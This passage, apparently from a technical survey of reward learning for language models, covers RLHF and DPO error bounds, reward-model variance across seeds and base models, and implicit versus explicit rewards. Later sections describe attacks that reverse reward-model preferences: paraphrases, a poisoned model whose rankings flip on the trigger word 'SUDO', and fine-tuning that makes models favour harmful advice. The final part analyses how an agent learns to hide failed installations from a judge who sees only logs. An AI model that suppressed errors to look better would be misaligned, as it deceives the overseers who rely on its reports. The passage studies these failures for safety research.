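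Several results support this explanation. Reward models that scored a whole summary at once predicted held-out preferences better than models that added up token log-probabilities, and including the reference policy, as DPO does, made the predictions even worse. The advantage of online training also nearly disappeared in two cases where it should if the explanation is right. Online training added about 1 percentage point at best with two-word summaries, which are hardly more complex to write well than to judge. It added nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, a reward that would let anyone who knew it copy out the best answer. Both tests used artificial labels, but online training still had an advantage in another experiment with GPT-4o labels and normal-length summaries, so the labels alone don't explain the change.

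### How much data each method needs

With limited data, the error also depends on the number of parameters to estimate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse rewards that are weighted sums of d_R fixed features, and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P fixed features, up to normalisation. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the estimation error in the policy's expected reward is

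√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO

Both methods also lose some reward by staying close to the reference policy. DPO can't avoid this by setting β near zero, because its estimation error would grow without limit. The best compromise is β proportional to √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of about √(d_P/n). Which method does better then depends on whether the reward or the policy has more dimensions.

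These results assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the reward features and that the policy features can express it too. The bounds also contain a coverage factor, which grows if the compared responses rarely differ in some feature. If the closest reward in the class is still wrong by up to ε, RLHF's bound increases by 2ε, and more data don't reduce this term. DPO can avoid this term by lowering β as the data grow, as long as the policy class still contains the regularised optimum. This agrees with the top right cell of the table above.

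A language model's features change during fine-tuning, so neither class describes it exactly. If the formulas applied anyway, the error bound after 100,000 comparisons would be about √(4,096/100,000) = 0.2 for a reward model that learned only the weights on a fixed embedding of 4,096 numbers. For a policy with 7 billion trainable parameters, it would be about 265. Nika and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a bound of 265 is uninformative. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much data a large network needs.

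A reward may also be simple despite having many features. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. A reward learner that looks for sparse solutions has an error of about (k log d)/n, but DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, because the policy's parametrisation hides the sparsity. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, these differ by a factor of roughly 100. This is a statistical version of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, in a setting where both methods satisfy realizability.

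### Guarantees for neural reward models

Some guarantees drop the assumption of fixed features and cover neural networks that learn their own. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of choosing the response with the highest learned score. It assumes that the true reward is smooth, so that a large enough network can approximate it but need not represent it exactly, and sets the network's size to balance approximation error against the error from finite data.

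They also introduce a margin condition, which requires clear preferences between the best response and every alternative. For any such pair, the fraction of prompts on which the best response wins with a probability within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). A value of α near 1 means that close calls are very rare, and α = 0 means no restriction. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the regret after N comparisons shrinks at the rate

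N^(−s / ((d + 2s)(3 − 2α)))

where d is the dimension of the input and s measures the smoothness of the reward.

When s = 1, the reward roughly has bounded slopes. With 10 input dimensions, halving the bound then takes about 4,000 times as much data if α is close to 1, and about 70 billion times as much with no margin condition. If the input is an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the factor exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰ even with the clearest preferences. The bound gives no useful assurance with less data, but it is an upper bound on regret, so it doesn't show that real reward models need that much.

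The other assumptions fit language models no better. The theorem requires enough comparisons to link all possible responses, and its error bound is divided by a number that measures how well they are linked. With K possible responses this number is at most 2/(K − 1), so for 10⁴⁷⁰ responses the bound is useless. The margin condition is also implausible for free text, because changing one unimportant word in the best response usually produces another that is almost as good. The network in the theorem also gets deeper as the data grow, and would have about a million layers with a million comparisons and 4,096 inputs.

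Luo and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic problems with 10 input dimensions and two actions, not on a language model. They trained networks on about 16,000 comparisons, varying the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose, but a wide range of intermediate sizes did almost equally well. Making more of the comparisons ambiguous increased regret, as the margin condition would suggest.

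*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a convergence rate for networks that score embeddings, and this rate depends partly on the embedding's dimension. Clear preferences help in choosing the best response, but not necessarily in measuring rewards. The paper recommends comparing responses that are relatively close in reward, because large gaps are hard to measure.

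High dimension may matter less if the data occupy only a small part of the space. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) studies a different task, estimating the value of a given policy using a reward learned from preferences. It assumes that states and actions lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface within the larger space, and that the reward and values vary smoothly along it. The error then depends mostly on the dimension of the surface. If a similar result held for Luo and colleagues' bound, with a 20-dimensional surface and clear preferences, halving the bound would still take about 4 million times as much data, instead of 10¹²⁰⁰ times. This improvement relies on human preferences varying smoothly over a language model's embeddings. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer, so the embedding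 would have to place such answers far apart.

### Inverse reinforcement learning by classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces reward learning from demonstrations to two standard problems that neural networks can handle. It assumes a soft-optimal expert and resolves the shaping ambiguity by requiring the average reward in each state, under a chosen policy μ, to equal a known value g(s). Knowing the reward of one action in each state, as in the bus-engine model, is a special case.

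The method, GenPQR, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Treat this log-policy minus g as a reward, and estimate the Q-function of μ under it by repeated regression.
3. Subtract the average Q-value under μ in each state and add g. The result is the reward.

The main theorem separates the errors of the two learned functions. Leaving out an overall coverage factor, the error in the reward is at most

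value error + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) × policy error

where C is another coverage constant, equal to 1 when the data come from μ's own long-run behaviour. Even then, policy error counts 10 times as much as value error at γ = 0.9 and 100 times as much at γ = 0.99, because a mistake in the log-policy affects the estimated value of every earlier state. The bound doesn't depend on the type of network, so better results about classification or regression would improve it directly.

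A guarantee for finite data requires more assumptions. Each regression's target must lie close to the class of functions being fitted (approximate realizability), at every iteration and not just the last. Every action must also have probability at least p > 0, and the policy error is multiplied by √(2/p). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this factor is at least 316. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a trillion, the factor is about 1.4 million.

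Text causes two further problems. Language-model training usually omits discounting, and at γ = 1 the bound is infinite. The coverage condition fails too. It compares the data with the states that μ visits in the long run, but a process that only appends tokens ends in the finished state and never returns to an unfinished text. Starting a new prompt after each response would fix this, and choosing the expert's policy as μ would give good coverage, but the learner would then need to know the expert's average reward after every unfinished text.

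The experiments used a synthetic environment with continuous states. With 200 trajectories and few examples of the action whose reward was known, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns part of the solution from that action alone. As the number of actions increased from 5 to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR's advantage came from sharing parameters, which let it use data on every action to estimate the value of each one. No experiment used more than 40 actions or involved a language model.

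## How neural reward models trained on the same data differ

A neural reward model can score any response, including the vast majority that are not in its training data. The training comparisons constrain those scores only indirectly, so two networks can fit the same data equally well and still score new responses differently. A network's scores for new responses depend partly on its random starting weights and on the pretrained language model, neither of which appears in the identification theorems.

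Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a prompt-only shift has no effect on the policy. Disagreement about responses missing from the data can matter much more. For example, the three responses to the earlier prompt have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the data include only comparisons of the first two, the two reward models below fit equally well, because each scores the first response 1 higher than the second.

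| Reward model | Scores | Optimal policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 0.784, 0.173, 0.042 |
| B | 1, 0, 3 | 0.239, 0.053, 0.708 |

The two reward models differ only on the third response, but a policy trained on B gives that response 71 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent.

### What the random seed decides

A standard reward model computes its score as r(x, y) = u · h(x, y). The hidden representation h is a list of a few thousand numbers that the language model produces after reading the prompt x and response y, and u is a list of weights of the same length. Suppose that training changes only u. Each comparison in which people preferred y₁ to y₂ then adds a positive multiple of h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂) to u. If the representations of the compared responses never differ in some direction, u keeps its random starting value in that direction, however long training lasts. Two runs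 with different seeds will then disagree about new responses whose representations differ in that direction.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. The variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4 on each of four benchmark sets. Score shifts that depend only on the prompt could have caused this, so they also measured the variance of the difference in score between the preferred and rejected responses, where such shifts cancel. That variance was also substantial, so shifts can't be the whole explanation. Differences in scale could still explain part of it without changing any rankings, although scale also affects the policy under a KL penalty.

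Banerjee and colleagues trained one model based on Gemma 2B, froze it, and then trained ten sets of 2,048 output weights in parallel, so the ten reward models differed only in those weights. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,060 steps, the optimiser could move each weight by roughly 0.02 at most, about the size of a typical random starting weight. Much of the disagreement among the models may therefore come from their random initialisation.

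Benchmark averages can hide such differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports training a reward model with five random seeds and testing it on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark with six categories. The scores varied by about 0.011 overall, but by 0.072 where the model had to resolve subtle differences in preference.

### Pretraining seeds and ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that the random seed used in pretraining affects a reward model more than the one used in fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training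 distribution. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

The models diverged when they were used to select responses. When one reward model picked the best of several candidates, models from the same pretraining run also scored its choice highly, while models from other runs scored it much lower. With 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. The gap persisted in larger models. Reinforcement learning widened it, because the policy moved towards responses that scored well under the specific reward model used to train it.

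One remedy is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. Prompt-only shifts are harmless in a single model, but they become a problem if the ensemble uses the lowest of its members' scores. If one member's scores for a prompt are all shifted down by 10 relative to the others', the lowest score will almost always be that member's, whatever the response. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues added the penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Averaging avoids the problem because a shift in one member moves the average by the same amount for every response to that prompt.

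Ensembles of reward models helped. On the summarisation task with the largest models, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy on 85.3 per cent of prompts, according to a larger reward model used as the judge. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3 per cent when they came from the same pretraining run and to 90 per cent when they came from different runs. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose, and this happened least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs.

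Ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same way to responses far from the training data. If so, agreement between reward models is weak evidence that a score is right, although disagreement is still a sign that the data don't determine the score.

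### Two rewards from one language model

The formula that turns a network's output into a score also affects which reward it learns. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model and trained on the same data with the same loss function. An explicit reward model computes u · h(x, y), as above. An implicit one uses the DPO formula, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Swamy and colleagues, among others, had found that implicit reward models predict held-out preferences less accurately than explicit ones.

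One possible reason is that raising a response's implicit reward also raises the probability of generating it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. But Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of generating a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still generate a correct answer less than once in 40 million attempts.

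Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit reward models are less accurate because writing a good response is harder than judging one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. They trained both kinds of reward model from a language model with a billion parameters to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new examples, the explicit model's accuracy was 0.980 and the implicit model's was 0.993. The language model behind the implicit reward did not produce a single valid route, even for the networks in its training data. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain why policies trained with DPO are often worse than those trained with RLHF, but it doesn't explain why implicit reward models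 are less accurate.

Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)]

where people preferred y₁ to y₂. The new response gains if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Pretrained representations reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response can gain even if it has no words in common with it.

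For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. In the simplest case, each response is one token and the model's representations are fixed. Suppose that people prefer "Yes" to "No". The language model computes each token's log-probability from that token's own row of weights, minus a normalising term that is the same for all tokens. This term cancels when the two responses are compared, so training changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The rewards of "Sure" and "Never" stay equal however long training lasts. The implicit reward model therefore resembles a table with a separate row for each token. Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on pairs of unseen one-token responses stays at 50 per cent, whatever the fixed representations are.

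The same theorem describes what an explicit reward model learns. Suppose some u ranks every training pair correctly, and consider the maximum-margin direction, which separates preferred from rejected representations by the widest margin. With enough training, the model will rank correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The direction does not depend on the starting weights. Random seeds still affect real reward models, but those models may not meet the theorem's conditions. Real comparisons often contradict each other, so there may be no u that ranks them all correctly, and developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data, long before the starting weights cease to matter.

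With longer responses, training can move an implicit reward in the wrong direction, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that would fit in its place, including synonyms. In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree with it. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2 per cent of the time.

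They then trained both kinds on real data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and using three random seeds for each. This time, training could also change the hidden representations. They trained some models on UltraFeedback, a general chat data set, and others on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
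|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models were better when the wording changed but the subject did not. The mathematics results were the most striking, because the implicit models did no better than chance on problems from a different source. Implicit models were about 10 points better when models trained on chat data had to judge mathematics and code. Neither kind learned anything useful in the last row, so that row isn't evidence for either. Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit models can do better in a new domain. They checked two other differences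 between the kinds, the reference policy in the implicit formula and the formula's use of representations from the middle of the response. Neither explained the gap.

### Preferences that come from the base model

If explicit reward models generalise through pretrained representations, different pretrained models should produce different rewards. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They used 54 variations of the questions "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?", and ranked possible answers by the scores each model gave them. The answers came from a list that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and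 communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

When scoring answers to the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium effect. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 5 and 0 in the Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 in the Llama-based ones.

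Christian and colleagues traced the pattern to the language models that reward training starts from. As answers to the positive questions, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of both models showed these preferences.

They also treated the difference between the two language models as a reward. By the formula behind DPO, log(π_Llama/π_Gemma) is a reward for which Llama would be the optimal policy if Gemma were the reference policy. Unweighted, this log ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they weighted it by the token's average probability under the two models. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" then scored highest on the "greatest thing ever" question, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in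 all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The ten open reward models differ in training data and methods as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of the base model by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in agency and communion rankings was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. They also varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 using a second data set. More data reduced the gap, and they estimate that overcoming it took at least about 100,000 comparisons. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

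Other base models may need more comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than those based on Gemma, and their gap with the other two had not closed after about 100,000 comparisons. Another group's pair of reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that group's training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and this may also preserve its leanings.

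These differences are more systematic than those between random seeds, because they recur across versions and sizes of the same model family. But single-word answers to abstract questions are probably rare in preference data, so the experiment measures the influence of pretraining where the comparisons provide little information. The influence could be much smaller for ordinary requests. Christian and colleagues expect policies trained on these rewards to inherit the differences, but they did not train any.

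*RewardBench 2* found that reward models ranked complete responses written by their own base model, or by a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect remained when the paper separated the reward models by training data. A reward model built from the same language model as the policy may therefore slightly favour what the policy already writes.

### Reversing a preference

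The explicit models of Razin and colleagues lost almost 9 points of accuracy when responses were reworded without any intent to mislead the models. Rewording intended to mislead them can do more damage. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of responses if it ranks them correctly but reverses the ranking after an edit that would not change a person's preference. The paper shows this instability in four reward models, including two that score highly on benchmarks.

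One method finds the words that most affect the score, asks GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the ranking flips. A second method adds a sentence to the better response warning that it may be harmful, and one to the worse response calling it helpful and safe. It is debatable whether this preserves the meaning, since a reader might reasonably take the warning into account. A third method applies only to a reward model for which earlier researchers had poisoned a tenth of the training data. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reverses that model's preferences.

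The test set contains only successful reversals, so it shows that they occur but not how often. The paper's attempts to repair them give some idea of what causes them. Its method learns a correction to the score from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden representation as a small number of active features chosen from a large set. The correction restored the right ranking for 81 to 100 per cent of pairs with appended sentences, but for only 21 to 82 per cent of paraphrased pairs, depending on the reward model and data set. Paraphrases are harder to correct because their effect is spread over many small changes in wording, whereas an appended sentence activates a few recognisable features.

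A small amount of further training can reverse preferences much more broadly. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two reward models that had learned from 26 million comparisons and fine-tuned them on 1,000 more, all about medicine or all about finance. In each new comparison, the label favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. They tested the models on advice in eight fields, including law, sport and computer security. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful response higher. After medical training, it scored the harmful response higher in 86.0 per cent of pairs from the seven other fields, and after financial training, in 97.3 per cent.

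This happens because fine-tuning fits only the new data, and nothing in it preserves the fit to the old data. A learner that fitted all the comparisons at once would not behave this way, since 1,000 new ones would hardly change the best fit to 26 million. A table would not either, because comparisons about medicine would not change its legal entries.

The change hardly shows in the model's benchmark results. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, both still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same model on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both responses were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. It then scored the harmful response higher in 9.5 per cent of test pairs, and the average gap between its scores for sound and harmful responses fell from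 37 points to 3. Narrow training of either kind therefore leaves the scores close together, but only harmful labels reverse most of the rankings.

Puri and Prakash also used the 1,000 comparisons to train the underlying language models with DPO. The Llama model then gave the harmful response a higher average log-probability per token in 67 to 71 per cent of pairs, up from 25 per cent, and the Qwen model did so in about 30 per cent, up from 23. The effect is smaller than in the explicit reward models, which fits Razin and colleagues' account that explicit reward models generalise by meaning and implicit ones by wording. If that is right, a preference for harmful advice should spread from medicine to law more easily in an explicit model. The comparison is inexact because average log-probability differs from the implicit reward.

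The reward models also learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama-based model favoured the harmful answer in 17 per cent of pairs after medical training and 37 per cent after financial training. Most of the results come from single runs, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the altered rewards.

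### Useful knowledge or unchosen values

One can view pretraining as a source of knowledge that the theorems leave out. Under the theorems, every reward that fits the data is equally possible, including one that scores a response high and its French translation low. A learner with only the data would have no basis for scoring unseen responses. Explicit reward models avoid this problem because pretraining has already given responses with similar meanings similar representations. Their success with the paraphrases in Razin and colleagues' controlled experiment depends entirely on this similarity.

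Christian and colleagues emphasise the other possibility, that pretraining supplies values nobody chose, and conclude that choosing a base model is a decision about values as well as performance. Their controlled runs partly support this. The two reward models learned from the same comparisons, so the difference between them must come from the base models, and at most one can match the preferences of the people who made those comparisons. But the researchers did not ask those people whether freedom or love is greater, so the experiment can't show which reward model is wrong. A reward model also can't start without any leaning, since it has to give both words some score.

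The same mechanism produces both effects, but only the first can be checked independently. A paraphrase should keep its original's rank because its meaning has not changed, and pretraining mostly helps reward models meet that standard. There is no similar rule for ranking freedom and love. Only further human judgements could settle that ranking, and until developers collect them, it depends on the base model. The narrowing gap between Gemma and Llama suggests that enough comparisons can override the base model's influence, although the results for Qwen suggest that this may take a large number.

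Developers could use reward models from different base families to choose which comparisons to collect, focusing on the responses where the models' scores differ most, because the existing data do not determine how to score them. This method would not have caught the lists and overlong summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found, because every reward model in those ensembles gave them high scores.

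## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons determine every return up to a constant, and therefore determine the best policy. Their theorem assumes that the judge sees both trajectories in full. But someone who rates an AI agent may see only a log of its work, or may not have time to check a long answer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) keep the theorem's other assumptions and study what goes wrong when the judge sees only part of each trajectory.

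### How good a trajectory looks

In their model, a trajectory s produces observations O(s), and several trajectories can produce the same observations. On seeing observations o, the judge assigns a probability B(s|o) to each trajectory that might lie behind them. This belief doesn't have to be accurate. The judge values the observations at the expected return under the belief,

(BG)(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s)

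where the sum runs over trajectories. The judge then chooses between two sets of observations according to the Bradley-Terry model, with these values in place of the true returns.

Standard RLHF treats the choices as comparisons of the trajectories themselves. With unlimited data, it learns the following return, up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s))

G_obs measures how good the trajectory looks to the judge. Training maximises its expected value, J_obs, instead of the true expected return J. DPO has the same problem, because it fits a policy to the same choices. More data or a better optimiser wouldn't help, since G_obs is exactly what the choices imply if one assumes the judge saw everything.

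### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress the CUDA installation's error messages. A failure then does not appear in the log, and it subtracts an extra r because the user dislikes hidden failures.

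The judge sees only the log. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, for a return of −4 − r. Let p_H be the probability that the judge assigns to a hidden failure. The table shows expected returns when r = 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return, p_H = 0.5 | Apparent return, p_H = 0.9 |
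|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With p_H = 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. A visible failure costs 5, while a log that doesn't mention CUDA costs only p_H(5 + r) in the judge's eyes. Hiding therefore looks better whenever

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

which is 0.83 in this case. If the user disliked hidden failures more, with r = 5, the threshold would fall to 0.5. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on simulated judgements with different values of p_H and r, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

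A more suspicious judge solves the problem here, but not if CUDA is unlikely to install. With a success rate of 10 per cent, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. Attempting to install CUDA returns −2.5 with normal logging and −3.4 with errors hidden. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, whereas an agent that hides errors leaves it only when the installation fails, so hiding errors looks better than stopping whatever the judge believes. If the judge's suspicion is below the threshold of 0.83, RLHF selects hiding errors. Above it, RLHF selects the attempt with normal logging, which returns 3.5 less than stopping and has only the advantage of showing that the agent isn't hiding anything.

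These failures depend on the judge having the same belief about every policy. If the judge knew which policy had produced the log, p_H would be 1 for the agent that hides errors and 0 for the agent that stops, and the judge would assign each its true value. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for any judge who knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly, but they consider this case unrealistic.

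### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. Writing E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for the average errors over the trajectories of policy π,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly optimal one:

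- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the judge. With p_H = 0.5 and a success rate of one half, hiding errors has an overestimation error of 1.5, and normal logging has none.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return. With p_H = 0.9 and a success rate of 10 per cent, the judge undervalues stopping by 5.4. The agent avoids this by attempting the installation with normal logging.

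"Deceptive" doesn't imply intent in this definition. It means only that the policy gains by making the judge's beliefs less accurate.

They prove that any policy optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy optimal for J but not for J_obs. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the other one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. By the equation above, either E⁺ must have risen or E⁻ must have fallen, and the remaining condition in each definition already holds.

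The argument doesn't assume a tabular setting or optimal policies. It applies to any two policies, including neural networks, where one looks better than the other but is worse. By the standard of the three verdicts, the theorem transfers. But it only classifies the ways a policy can look better than it is. Whether training produces such a policy, and how much true reward is lost, depend on the environment and the judge.

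A second example shows that one environment can produce both failures. An agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python package. Under the default settings, the log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one. A verbose setting also records a success, which lowers the return by 1 because the user dislikes long logs. If NumPy installs half of the time, the average return is 3 with the default settings, 2.5 with the verbose setting and 1 if the agent stops after installing Python.

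A log that mentions only Python can mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent stopped before trying to install it. If the judge thinks the probability of success is above 0.3, RLHF selects stopping, because the agent gets some credit for that installation anyway. Below 0.3, RLHF selects the verbose setting.

### When the learner knows the judge's belief

Standard RLHF fails in these examples partly because it assumes the wrong model of the judge. A learner that knew B could look for a return whose believed values match the judge's choices. Lang and colleagues prove that this determines the true return up to a constant and an element of

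ker B ∩ im Γ

The ambiguity is the set of return functions that are in both the image of Γ and the kernel of B. Γ adds up state rewards along each trajectory, so its image contains every return function that some reward can produce. The kernel of B contains every return function whose expected value under the judge's belief is zero for all observations. Adding a function from the ambiguity to the true return changes none of the judge's choices.

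This ambiguity can change the best policy, whereas potential shaping, which also leaves the judge's choices unchanged in the fully observed case, never does. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log with or without suppressed errors, so the judge's choices depend only on the average value of the two outcomes under the judge's belief. If the judge thinks them equally likely, the true rewards of 10 for each outcome fit the data no better than 20 for success with hidden errors and 0 for success with normal logging. With a success rate of one half and r = 1, hiding errors becomes the best policy once the reward for success with hidden errors is raised, and the reward for success with normal logging lowered, by more than 0.5 each.

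In the NumPy example, there is no ambiguity about the returns, because the same states also appear in trajectories that the judge can identify. Trying to install NumPy without Python fails visibly and returns 1 less than doing nothing, so a failure lowers the return by 1. Installing Python and then failing to install NumPy returns 0, so installing Python and stopping must return 1. If the judge values the ambiguous log at 1.5 and gives a successful NumPy installation a probability of 0.1, success must return 6, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5.

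Lang and colleagues tested this kind of learner on both examples. They gave the reward model a separate number for each state, fitted it to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated judge, and computed the best policy for the learned reward. The table compares the policies and shows each one's regret in brackets, calculated from the true returns above.

| Example and judge's belief | Best policy | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the belief |
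|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, p_H = 0.5 | Normal logging | Hides errors (0.5) | Hides errors (0.5) |
| CUDA, 10% success, p_H = 0.9 | Stop | Normal logging (3.5) | Stops (0) |
| NumPy, belief in success 0.9 | Default settings | Stops (2) | Default settings (0) |
| NumPy, belief in success 0.1 | Default settings | Verbose setting (0.5) | Default settings (0) |

Knowledge of the belief led to the optimal policy in three of four cases. In the second row, however, the data still leave some ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

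A learner that knows the judge's belief can even do worse than standard RLHF. Suppose actions a and b look identical to the judge and have a reward of 0, while c looks different and has a reward of 1. Standard RLHF correctly selects c. If the judge thinks a and b are equally likely, rewards of 2 for a, −2 for b and 1 for c would explain the same choices, because a and b still average 0. A learner that inferred those rewards would select a.

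In practice, the learner would know the belief only approximately. For cases without ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in B causes at most a proportionally small error in the learned return. But the constant can be large if the judge's choices barely depend on some part of the return. In the last row of the table, the true belief is 0.1 and the true return for a successful installation under the default settings is 6. A learner that assumed a belief of 0.05 would infer a return of 11, and one that assumed 0.2 would infer 3.5. Any assumed belief above 0.125 puts the inferred return below the verbose setting's 5, so the learner would select the verbose setting, as standard RLHF does.

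### From trajectories to features

The same theorem is less useful for text. It removed the ambiguity in the NumPy example because a few states recurred in many trajectories. In the token-level MDP, each complete response ends in its own state, so every return function can be produced by some reward, and the ambiguity is the whole kernel of B. The kernel generally includes harmful changes, because whenever two transcripts look the same to the judge, the learner can raise the return of one and lower that of the other without affecting any choice. A reward model with shared parameters could rule out some of these changes, but only under realizability.

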